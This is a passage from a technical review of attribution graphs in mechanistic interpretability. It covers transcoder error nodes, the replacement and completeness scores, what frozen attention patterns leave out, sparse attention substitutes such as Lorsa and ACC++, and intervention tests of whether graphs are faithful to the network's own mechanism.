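| Per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 | 2.9 |

The two dictionaries leave almost the same share of each node's input unexplained. The per-layer graph does much worse on the replacement score mostly because its paths are longer, and each extra edge is another chance to pass through an error node. This agrees with the path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7 measured on a different prompt.

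An analogy prompt shows where the extra edges come from. When the model saw Zagreb matched with Croatia and had to complete the pair for Copenhagen, its per-layer graph had a path of length 7 containing only Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaced this chain with features in layer 1. If each of the seven links took 5% of its input from error nodes, only about 70% of the influence would survive the chain. A missing feature in the middle would be worse because it would cut off the trace at that point, which Ameisen and colleagues call "chain-breaking". The CLT scores higher, but its shorter path may leave out steps that the original network takes.

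Across the researchers' 260 test prompts, replacing per-layer transcoders with a CLT improved the average scores more than any other change they made. Adding features also helped a great deal, with diminishing returns.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) has since reported higher scores for two smaller models, GPT-2 and Meta's open model Llama-3.2-1B, with a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95. The paper presents an open-source library that trains CLTs and computes their graphs with *circuit-tracer*. Its Llama CLT has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, about a million in total, and took 17 hours to train on eight H100 processors.

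These figures don't show that the newer CLTs are better than the 10-million-feature one. The model sizes differ, and the paper gives only approximate scores for the two models together and doesn't identify the prompts. The newer CLTs explain only 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, compared with 88.5% for the large CLT for the 18-layer model. Since they reconstruct less but score higher, they were probably tested on easier graphs. The scores also imply an average walk of four edges, twice the length in the table, so the library may calculate them differently.

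The scores also vary with prompt length. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports both scores for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, and both rose with conversation length. The cause is unknown. Longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or the tokens' own embeddings may account for less of the total influence. Either way, a difference in scores between a short prompt and a long one may be due to their lengths.

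Draye and colleagues tried training a dictionary directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy, so they went back to minimizing reconstruction error as a substitute. Other researchers use the influence of error nodes as data. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), a classifier that checks a model's reasoning receives the total and average influence of the error nodes along with other statistics of each graph.

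### Counting what researchers leave out

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph before reading it. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the strongest ones until they account for about 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the input to the node it leads to by that node's influence, and keep the strongest edges that make up 98% of the total score. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

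When the researchers score the smaller graph, they count every removed node as an error node. The table shows the effect on one prompt about completing an acronym.

| Share of influence kept | Completeness score | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

A pruned graph with a completeness of 0.70 is therefore missing both computation that the dictionary failed to capture and computation that the researchers pruned. They can recover the pruned part by restoring nodes. Reporting the unpruned score next to the pruned one lets readers separate the two losses.

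Memory limits on tracing can have a similar effect. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes trace only the most influential nodes and count untraced nodes as errors. A cap such as the 7,500 features that Hanna and Ameisen used for their Qwen-3 models can therefore affect the scores on a long prompt, even when the dictionary is good.

Neuronpedia also scores the small diagrams that researchers draw from a graph by gathering features into labelled groups. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), these scores count only grouped features as explained. Here the replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that flows through the groups, and the completeness score is the weighted share of inputs that come from them. Either score can be low simply because the user grouped few features, so neither should be compared with the scores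 for the full graph.

Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their simplified diagrams. The diagrams leave out features that the computation needs but that reveal little, such as those that detect a mathematics problem in an addition prompt. Leaving these out is reasonable for illustration, but without a score, readers can't tell how much of the output a diagram accounts for.

Good scores also don't show that researchers understand the features, because a feature counts as explained even if its label is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues describe the gap between their labels and what the features respond to as another major source of error, and they consider most labels much too coarse to predict exactly when a feature will be active. They could check the labels of the addition features directly by computing each feature's activity on all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99. They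 found numerous mistakes in labels based on example texts alone. For example, they had thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9.

### What the errors contain

Experiments with SAEs show that error nodes often hold more than random noise, since removing them does considerable harm. In circuits for subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues found that removing the error nodes of the residual stream did far more damage than removing those of the MLP and attention outputs. One likely reason is that an SAE on the residual stream has to reconstruct everything the stream carries from earlier layers, so its error may contain contributions from any of those layers, whereas a transcoder's error covers the output of a single MLP.

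Later experiments on Gemma 2 2B looked at where that damage comes from. The model had to choose a plural verb to follow a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate". In all but the last two layers, researchers replaced the residual stream's error nodes at the last word with their average values over the dataset. The circuit then recovered only 13% of the model's performance, where 0% is the performance of a circuit with every node averaged out.

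They next reset selected SAE features to their values in the original run, without restoring any errors. Restoring 25 features at layer 18 raised the figure to about 60%. Restoring three features in each layer from 16 to 21 brought it back to about 100%. Much of what the errors contributed therefore passed through a few later features that the SAEs captured.

The errors might contain partial results that several layers combine into a feature, which SAEs trained on one layer at a time could miss until the feature is complete. They might also contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn, or older and weaker versions of features they did learn. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because restoring the later features would repair the output in every case. It is also preliminary and covers only one task.

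Engels and colleagues found that SAE errors in Gemma 2 were partly predictable from the SAE's input, which also suggests structure instead of noise. It is uncertain how far any of this applies to transcoders. A CLT feature can write to many layers at once, so it could capture results that several layers build up together, but large gaps remain, as in the obfuscated malware request.

### Editing one fact and watching the error nodes

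In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) deliberately created a gap in a dictionary. They changed a single fact in Gemma 2 2B with MEMIT, which adjusts MLP weights in several layers so that the model gives a new answer. After one edit, for example, the model completed a sentence about the Eiffel Tower's location with "Rome" instead of "Paris". They kept the 426,000-feature CLT that other researchers had trained on the unedited model and used it to compute graphs for both models.

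Across 20 edits, the replacement score on prompts about the edited fact fell by a median of about 0.3, while the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Scores also fell on rephrased prompts but barely changed on prompts about other subjects with the same original answer. After the Eiffel Tower edit, the replacement score was 0.49.

This experiment has an advantage over studies of natural errors, because the researchers know what the dictionary is missing. The CLT still reconstructs what the MLPs did before the edit, so any difference the edited weights make to an MLP's output goes into the error node. Friedman and Song interpret the lower scores as a sign that error nodes contain what the CLT can no longer model. An error node can thus hold a specific piece of knowledge that determines the answer.

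Completeness drops much less than the replacement score, so a researcher watching only completeness might overlook a serious gap. By the formula for the two scores, completeness falls by $1/K$ times the fall in the replacement score if the average walk length $K$ stays the same. With an average walk of five edges, a drop of 0.3 in the replacement score would lower completeness by only 0.06.

Friedman and Song also trained the CLT further on the edited model's activations, using general encyclopedia text. This didn't restore the replacement score, perhaps because such text rarely involves the edited fact. A dictionary reused after a model has changed can score well on average on ordinary text but fail on the knowledge that changed.

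They mainly wanted to use the difference between the two graphs to find features related to the fact. The raw differences were of little use because, across 500 edits, more than 94% of the nodes in a typical edited graph counted as newly active. The researchers then cut this to 14% by keeping only nodes whose activation had changed more than that of 99% of the nodes on the prompts about other subjects.

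To test the selected features, they changed them in the unedited model and checked whether its answer moved as it had under the edit. Without the filter, the top 5% of newly active features raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by influence alone. The two methods lowered the old answer's score about equally well, and with the filter the simpler influence ranking did better. The comparison finds some useful features, but it cannot show what the error nodes contributed because it selects only among features the old CLT already had.

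### Using neurons to avoid dictionary error

Arora and colleagues avoid dictionary error by using the model's own MLP neurons as nodes. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions and a constant, so nothing is left over. In the SAE circuits they used for comparison, an error term could become a node if its importance was high enough, and that part of the circuit had no interpretation.

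Researchers still need to make the neurons linear before they can divide a neuron's input among its causes. The MLPs in Llama 3.1 use the SiLU function, $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Arora and colleagues hold $\sigma(x)$ at its value on the prompt, along with the attention patterns and normalization denominators. If a neuron's input on the prompt is 2, then $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88 and the output is 1.76. If the input changed to 1, the linear version would give 0.88, but the true output is 0.73. So the method has no dictionary error on the prompt, but it has an approximation error when the neuron's input changes.

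The same MLPs also multiply pairs of numbers, which leads to double counting. For the product $3 \times 2 = 6$, multiplying each factor by its gradient assigns 6 to each, or 12 in total. Arora and colleagues halve the gradient at each multiplication, so the assigned amounts add up to 6. This keeps the total importance the same from layer to layer. The calculation takes one backward pass, while the older method they compared it with took ten.

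They use this linear model only to choose the neurons. To test a circuit, they run the original network with every neuron outside the circuit set to its average value over a dataset. A bad approximation can therefore lead them to pick the wrong neurons, but it can't inflate the test result. For subject-verb agreement, circuits of about 200 neurons passed this test almost perfectly.

Arora and colleagues also report a completeness score, but theirs measures how much of the task performance remains after they remove the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 0, because the model should not be able to do the task without it, whereas a perfect attribution graph scores 1.

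A graph built from neurons still omits some of them, because a graph with every neuron is too large to read. When researchers keep only the strongest neurons, the rest count as unexplained. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, the neurons then had lower replacement scores than one of the two families of transcoders. Many neurons are also polysemantic, so researchers may only be replacing an unlabeled error node with a neuron whose label is unreliable.

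For some questions, the neurons do have clear roles. Arora and colleagues repeated an earlier CLT case study in which the model must name the capital of the state containing a given city. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changed the model's answer by adjusting those neurons.

The analysis is specific to particular prompts, because the frozen values of $\sigma(x)$, the attention patterns and the denominators all come from one input. The agreement benchmark has four sentence templates. For each template, Arora and colleagues average the importance scores over 300 pairs of sentences, each with its own linear model, to get one set of neurons. Different neurons could matter in freely written text.

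## What frozen attention patterns leave out

The transcoders' mistakes appear in an attribution graph as error nodes, but nothing in the graph marks the part of the computation that freezing the attention patterns leaves out.

### Copying and pattern formation

Let $x_q$ be the residual stream at the position that reads, called the query position, and $x_k$ the stream at a position it may read from, called the key position. An attention head $h$ scores the pair with a fixed matrix, and the softmax function turns its scores into the weights of the attention pattern:

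$$s_h(q,k) = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}^h\, x_k, \qquad A_h(q,k) = \frac{e^{s_h(q,k)}}{\sum_j e^{s_h(q,j)}} .$$

The head then copies information with a second fixed matrix:

$$\mathrm{out}_h(q) = \sum_k A_h(q,k)\, W_{OV}^h\, x_k .$$

The QK ("query" and "key") circuit computes the attention pattern, and the OV ("output" and "value") circuit copies information between positions. The local replacement model keeps the OV circuit but treats the attention weights $A_h$ from the QK circuit as constants. This makes the edges linear, but the graph omits every effect that a feature has through the attention scores.

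Suppose an attention head gives two earlier tokens scores of 3 and 1, which makes the first token's attention weight 0.88. At full weight, copying from the first token would add 5 to the correct answer's logit, so the head adds 4.4. Suppose also that a feature at the query position supplies all of the first token's score. Without that feature, the scores would be 0 and 1, the first token's weight would fall to 0.27, and the head would add only 1.3 from that token. In the local replacement model, the weight is frozen at 0.88, so the head still adds 4.4 after researchers remove the feature.

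The global replacement model computes its own attention patterns instead of freezing them, so the same feature affects where the head attends. But each attention score multiplies a query and a key computed from residual streams that have drifted from their values in the original model. The global model also keeps the original attention heads, so even when a head attends to the right token, we still can't tell from the model why it does.

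### Two prompts that the graphs did not explain

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) returns to two prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku that the March 2025 graphs did not explain. The first is a short text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt", which the model follows with "Sally". The graph has a strong direct edge from "Sally" features at the earlier name to the "Sally" logit. This edge shows that the model copied the name from earlier in the text, but not why it attended to that word.

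The second prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answers "B". In the graph, "B" features at the letter in the prompt connect to the "B" logit, directly or through features that promote saying "B". To choose which letter to copy, the model must have identified 1945 as the right year, but the graph does not show how it did so. If the model had wrongly answered "C", the graph would presumably have looked much the same, with an edge from the letter C to the "C" logit.

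### Why no error node appears

Error nodes cover only the MLPs because frozen attention heads are not reconstructed. Each head applies its original matrices and attention weights to the original residual stream, so its output on the prompt is correct.

The replacement and completeness scores don't measure this omission either. Both count an edge from the letter B to the output as explained, because it starts at a known node. If that edge supplied the whole logit, both scores would be 1 even though the graph contained nothing about the year. A feature that affects the output only through attention scores has no influence in the graph, so pruning removes it. Perturbation tests also miss its effect if they freeze attention.

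Researchers therefore have to infer from the graph's structure that attention effects are missing. One sign is a direct edge from a word in the prompt to the same word in the output. Another is a prompt word that should matter but has almost no influence. In the acronym graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" contributes little to the "DAG" logit. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns.

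### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues explain a head's score by splitting it into contributions from pairs of features. They train an SAE on the residual stream at each layer, which lets them write the stream at any position as a sum of feature vectors $v_i$ with activations $a_i$, a constant $b$ and the SAE's error $\epsilon$. Multiplying out the score gives

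$$s_h(q,k) = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{q}\, a_j^{k}\,\bigl(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}^h\, v_j\bigr) + \text{terms that contain } b \text{ or } \epsilon .$$

The terms add up exactly to the score. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs, so researchers sort them by size and examine the largest. In 2024, Ge and colleagues gave an example of a single SAE feature helping to form an attention pattern. Kamath and colleagues later extended the analysis to whole attribution graphs.

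They first need to know which heads carry an edge. For a source feature $s$ at position $p_s$ and a target feature $t$ at position $p_t$ in the next layer, head $h$ contributes

$$a_s\, a_t\,\bigl(v_t^{\top} W_{OV}^h\, v_s\bigr)\,A_h(p_t,p_s) .$$

They call this the head loading. An edge between distant transcoder features can run through an enormous number of chains of heads, but using SAE features at every layer limits each path to a single head.

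For the "Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried the name to the second "Aunt". Their attention scores combined two simple searches, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles. Earlier in the text, other heads had moved the information that "Sally" follows "Aunt" onto the "Sally" token. These other heads matched first-name features at the query position with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the key position.

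To test this account, the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the selected heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This is good evidence that the features direct attention, because the intervention did not change the information being copied. The researchers had to intervene on 3–10% of the model's heads to produce the effect. Fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, which suggests that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

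For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of the right option. A constant term at the query position made the heads generally tend to attend to correct answers, and signs of a multiple-choice format strengthened this tendency. Kamath and colleagues supported this explanation by lowering the feature at option B and raising it at A or C. The graph now showed the step where the model recognized the right year, though they could only partly trace it. The "correct answer" features received input from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

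The original graphs add up the contributions of all attention heads, so they cannot show which heads carry an edge. This can hide why a model answers similar prompts differently. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both graphs led back to fairly generic noun features on "banana" that did not account for the different answers. However, the edges ran through different heads. One set attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and another when it did not. On the yellow prompt, the researchers raised a "red" feature and lowered a "yellow" one where these heads computed their queries, and the answer changed to "No". The same two sets of heads distinguished $18+5=23$ from $18+6=23$.

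Attributing scores does not fully explain an attention pattern, because softmax weights depend on the differences between scores. In the example with scores of 3 and 1, suppose one feature contributes 2 to each. Removing it leaves scores of 1 and −1, and the weights stay at 0.88 and 0.12. A list of contributions to the first token's score would still rank that feature as important. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of competing tokens, but they have no automatic way to find which of those tokens matter. In models that encode position by rotating the query and key vectors, each score also depends partly on the tokens' positions, which the residual-stream features do not contain.

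### Sparse replacements for attention layers

Another approach replaces the attention layers as well as the MLPs. A transformer layer has only a few heads, and several may work together on one function while each also takes part in others. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) calls this attention superposition and introduces a substitute called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. A Lorsa layer has thousands of heads, of which only a few are active at any token. Each computes an attention pattern $A$ with its own learned weights and moves a single number:

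$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\bigl(w_V^{\top} x_j\bigr), \qquad \text{output at position } i = z_i\, w_O .$$

The vector $w_V$ determines what the head reads, and $w_O$ determines what it writes. If the head gives two tokens attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and reads 4 and −1 from them, they contribute 2.8 and −0.3, and its activation is 2.5. Researchers can therefore treat the head as a feature and see how much each token contributed to its activation. In an automated evaluation, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as SAE features.

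*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies Lorsa and transcoders together to Leela Chess Zero, a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead and represents a position as 64 tokens, one per square. Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently each unit responded to the same thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and the network's own MLP neurons 2.05. The players saw the Lorsa features without the squares they attended to, which probably lowered that score. The comparison does not include the network's original attention heads, so it does not measure how much Lorsa improves on them.

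In one chess position, White could checkmate immediately by taking on h7 with the queen. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues found Lorsa features that moved information about the squares controlled by White's bishop. They trace the checkmate's lower probability to features that gave too much weight to defensive duties involving a pawn on g2, and offer this as a possible explanation of the network's blind spots.

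Their edges also differ from those of an attribution graph. They subtract a feature's contribution from the residual stream, let the run continue normally, and record the relative change in each later feature's activation. Attention patterns can change in response to the subtraction, so an edge includes effects through pattern formation, copying, and intermediate features, and the method does not separate them.

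The same combination exists for language models. The OpenMOSS research group introduced "Complete Replacement Models" in February 2026, according to the project page for *Llamascopium*, its software framework for training sparse dictionaries. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public tool that draws these models' graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Selecting a Lorsa node shows the individual features and query-key pairs that contribute most to its attention score.

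These attributions explain the attention pattern of Lorsa, the substitute for the original attention layer. Lorsa learns to reproduce that layer's output, but it could do so while attending to different tokens than the original heads do. Researchers would need to check the original patterns before concluding that the network attends for the same reasons.

### What the added dictionaries do to the error budget

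Let $S_\ell$ be the sparse substitute for attention at layer $\ell$. It makes a fresh error $f_\ell = \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) - S_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$, so the recursion for the global replacement model becomes

$$d_\ell = d_{\ell-1} + \Delta S_\ell + \Delta T_\ell - e_\ell - f_\ell ,$$

where $\Delta S_\ell$ is the substitute's response to the drifted stream. Each layer now adds two fresh errors, and the attention patterns come from learned weights that may respond badly to unfamiliar inputs.

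A local replacement model can still match the original exactly if it stores the new attention errors too. For a 20-token prompt in the 18-layer model, it would store 360 attention errors in addition to the 340 MLP errors. Attention features also lengthen the graph's paths. If every node takes 10% of its input from error nodes, a path of three edges keeps 73% of its influence. Inserting an attention feature into each edge doubles the length to six and leaves 53%.

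Kamath and colleagues tried adding SAEs on attention outputs. They also tried multitoken transcoders, which are described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Each transcoder feature uses a weighted mixture of the original heads' patterns. With both methods, errors accumulated in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the attributions.

They chose SAEs on the residual stream instead because each SAE reconstructs the whole stream from scratch, so the unexplained part at any layer is only that SAE's own error. However, these SAEs do not replace the MLPs, so edges through an MLP are gradient estimates, which may hold only very close to the prompt. The SAE errors also affect each attention score through both the query and the key. Suppose a head's query value is 2.5, with 2 from features and 0.5 from error, and its key value is 2, with 1.6 from features and 0.4 from error. The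 score is their product, 5, but pairs of features account for only $2 \times 1.6 = 3.2$, or 64% of it, even though features account for 80% of each value.

Better training can reduce Lorsa's errors. Many of its parameters are dead, meaning they never contribute. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) suggests that part of the cause is a mismatch between random initialization and attention outputs, which lie mostly within a subspace of the residual stream. Initializing the Lorsa heads within the dimensions the original heads use, with query and key weights taken from those heads, sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved reconstruction.

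### Tracing attention without a replacement model

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, February 2026) introduced ACC++, a method that avoids reconstruction error by working on the original network. It needs one run per prompt. Since the residual stream is a sum of earlier components' outputs, ACC++ can identify which of them made a head attend to a particular token.

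ACC++ first uses singular value decomposition to split an attention head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side. It then projects each earlier component's output onto each direction. Every combination of component and direction is a candidate signal, and the candidates' contributions add up exactly to the scores before softmax. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the final attention weight and removes them, strongest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals form the explanation. ACC++ then repeats the procedure for the earlier heads that wrote those signals.

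ACC++ measures the attention weight after softmax, so it would give no credit to the feature that added 2 to both scores in the earlier example. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presented its predecessor, which used a linear approximation of the weight and produced much larger graphs. The table compares the two methods on a standard task in which the model must work out which of two named people receives something.

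| Model | Nodes, older method | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, older method | Edges, ACC++ | Interpretable ACC++ signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The last column shows how many signals had a description, written by a language model, that fitted strongly activating texts significantly better than random ones. This is a weak test, and the largest of the three models has the smallest share of signals that pass it. Removing signals one at a time in ranked order may also miss a smaller set that would work as well.

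ACC++ instead leaves the computation inside MLPs unexplained. It traces attention decisions and treats each MLP as a single component that writes a signal. In the multiple-choice question, it might identify an MLP whose output led a head to attend to the right option, but researchers would still need a transcoder or an analysis of the neurons to see how that MLP recognized the year.

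## Testing whether the graph shows the network's own mechanism

An attribution graph describes how the local replacement model reaches an output, but the original network may get there by different steps. Researchers test the graph by changing features in the original network and comparing the effects with those the graph predicts. For example, if the graph shows that feature A activates feature B, and B raises a word's score, then suppressing A should weaken B and lower the score. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the effects match the predictions.

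An intervention gives better evidence that the graph shows the network's own mechanism than matching outputs does. In an example from *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), researchers replace a "Texas" feature with a "California" feature while a model works out a state capital, and the model answers "Sacramento". Although the features belong to the transcoder, the changed answer comes from the original model.

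Researchers have to make the change in the original network because the graph comes from the local replacement model and would mostly agree with that model by construction. Mazur and colleagues, who make this point about their image generator, removed single features from the original network, ran it, and measured the new inputs to 86 features from their case studies.

### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

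To multiply a feature's activation $a$ by a factor $M$ in a per-layer transcoder, researchers add $(M-1)\,a\,d$ to the MLP's true output, where $d$ is the feature's decoder vector. A factor of 0 removes the feature (ablation), and a factor of −1 reverses its contribution. The rest of the MLP's output stays the same, including the part the transcoder doesn't capture.

A CLT feature writes to several layers, so changing its output at each of them as the network runs can count its effect twice. Suppose the MLP at layer 2 writes 4 to the residual stream, and the MLP at layer 3 reads this and writes half as much, 2. A single CLT feature with an activation of 4 and decoder weights of 1 and 0.5 reproduces both. Removing the feature should lower the total from 6 to 0. If researchers subtract 4 at layer 2, the MLP at layer 3 reads 0 and writes 0. Subtracting the feature's 2 at layer 3 as well brings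 the total to −2.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, take the MLP outputs in that range from the unmodified run, add the change in the feature's contribution to each, and hold the results fixed. Only layers after the range respond freely. In the example, they would hold layer 2 at $4-4=0$ and layer 3 at $2-2=0$, which gives the correct total.

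The range can't cover every layer, because then no MLP could respond and there would be nothing to test. Patching also hides some effects within the range. If researchers patch layers 1 to 5, features at layer 3 may change, but the MLPs at layers 4 and 5 can't respond to those changes.

Researchers can use this to find which layers a path passes through. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the features for "Analytics" raise the score of "DAG" mostly through feature groups such as "say _A", at layer 13 and above. The effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features should therefore level off as the end of the range approaches layer 13. It should shrink after that, because the patch then also holds the intermediate features fixed.

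Iterative patching includes a feature's indirect effects within the range of layers. After changing the feature, researchers recompute the features at each layer, decode them, and pass the result to the next layer, then put the final residual stream back into the original network. This method relies on the replacement model inside the range, and errors build up with each round of encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges because it is more precise.

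### What the case studies confirmed

Most of the interventions by Ameisen and colleagues test groups of related features. In the acronym example, reversing the features for each word suppressed the features for its initial, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" features. In another prompt, the model had to name Michael Jordan's sport. Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" features or the "sport" features sharply lowered the score of "basketball" but affected the other group less, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

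For the prompt 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because the last digit of 6 + 6 is 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which path would change, but a simple reading of it didn't reliably predict the new answer.

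Some of the agreement is nearly automatic. Suppose feature A supplies 2 of feature B's input of 5. If researchers remove A, hold the MLPs between them fixed and freeze attention, B's input falls to 3 by arithmetic alone. Ameisen and colleagues say that such tests are "nearly forced" to confirm direct edges, and certain to do so when the patch ends at the layer where B reads its input.

An experiment that shows only that suppressing A weakens B provides little evidence for the whole path, because it doesn't test what happens after B. If B activates C and C raises the score of a word, the original MLPs have to carry the effect from B to C, and they could respond differently from the transcoders.

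### The March 2025 measurements

Ameisen and colleagues also ran three broader tests. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured the KL divergence between the original model's predictions before and after. A feature's influence on the output along all paths predicted this change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. Multi-step paths therefore carry information about the original network.

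They also tested influence between pairs of features on 20 prompts. They removed each feature with constrained patching, from the layer where it reads to two layers later, and recorded how the activations of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between the influence in the graph and the size of the measured effect was 0.72. It would be 1 if ranking the pairs by influence and by effect gave the same order. In the prompts they plotted, few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a large effect but little influence.

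A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs point to the right features, but it compares only rankings, so it doesn't show whether the predicted sizes are right. The test also used absolute values, so a feature that suppressed another when the graph implied activation would still count as a success. Pairs connected by direct edges probably raise the correlation too, because the patch nearly guarantees that their predicted and measured effects agree.

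The third test compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original. The researchers froze attention patterns in both models, made the same change to the residual stream at one token, and measured how the activations changed at each later layer. They made this change by altering an earlier feature, adding a feature's encoder vector, or adding a random vector. They consider the first kind the most realistic, because a random vector may lie in directions the network hardly uses and an encoder vector lies in the direction to which the replacement is most sensitive.

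One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have the same error, $2(1-0.8)=0.4$. Predicting no response would give an error of 1. The discrepancies compounded over the following layers, much as errors do in the global replacement model.

The error in the response's direction grew gradually, and the error in its size grew much faster. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that much of the error in size comes from the frozen normalization denominators, which can't adjust when the residual stream changes.

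Larger CLTs had lower reconstruction error and better graph scores, but they did not predict the response more accurately. They predicted its direction about as well as smaller ones did, with signs of a slight decline in the largest, and made larger errors in its magnitude. Better graph scores therefore can't show that a graph has become more faithful.

Per-layer transcoders and the CLT had similar cosine similarities. The per-layer transcoders had lower normalized error one layer after the change, but for the largest dictionaries their error grew slightly faster over the next few layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the CLT's direct connections to later layers may give it an advantage there.

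These results seem to conflict with the successful case studies, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. One difference is that the case studies mostly checked only whether a group of features rose or fell, whereas the third test compared the whole pattern of activations. The researchers conclude that the circuits may be accurate "at a very coarse level" and that their predictions are much worse many layers after a change.

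### Choices that make agreement easier or harder

The result of an intervention depends on how strongly researchers change a feature and where they change it. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of strengths as ad hoc. Setting features to zero often changed the output too little, so they instead set the features to negative multiples of their original activations. When they added a feature that had been inactive, they often used a value much higher than it normally reaches. They suspect that normal-sized changes aren't enough because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

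In the acronym example, reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the answer, partly because that group has one feature while "say D_" has six. Increasing the factor to −5 produced a visible effect. For each group, the researchers also chose the range of layers that lowered the answer's score the most. These choices are reasonable for finding out whether a mechanism exists at all, but reporting the best of several strengths and ranges makes a positive result more likely even if the graph is partly wrong.

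*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes the same point in general terms. It proposes a statistical test that makes matching changes to an explanation and the neural network it describes, then compares the outcomes. One setting determines how severe the changes are, and the claim being certified depends on that setting. An explanation that holds up under mild changes may fail under severe ones, so the result should be reported with a description of the changes used.

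Freezing attention during the intervention also limits what the test can show. For the multiple-choice question about World War II, Ameisen and colleagues found that freezing attention "locks the answer", so changing features could not have shown how the model chose the right option.

If removing a feature has no effect, that does not prove the feature plays no part in the computation. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), which develops methods for finding small circuits of CLT features, reports that most features had no effect when removed one at a time. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had a measurable effect. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since other features can do the same work. Researchers may therefore have to remove several similar features together.

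### Features that switch on during the intervention

Attribution graphs normally contain only the features that were active on the prompt, but an intervention can activate others. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how much this affects predictions for SAEs, using pairs of TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Most of the results are for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, where each SAE has 32,768 features and keeps the 16 strongest at each position.

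At 512 positions, Li multiplied the activation of each active layer-3 feature by 0, 0.5 or 0.9 and measured how the layer-4 features changed. The graph's predictions used derivatives computed before the intervention and covered only the layer-4 features that were already active. Li also tried a "margin graph", which adds the predicted change to every feature's score and reselects the 16 highest-scoring features. The error is the length of the difference between the predicted and actual changes, divided by the length of the actual change, so a prediction of no change has an error of 1.

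| Change to the layer-3 feature | Median error, standard graph | Median error, margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Halved | 0.702 | 0.042 |
| Reduced by a tenth | 0.017 | 0.010 |

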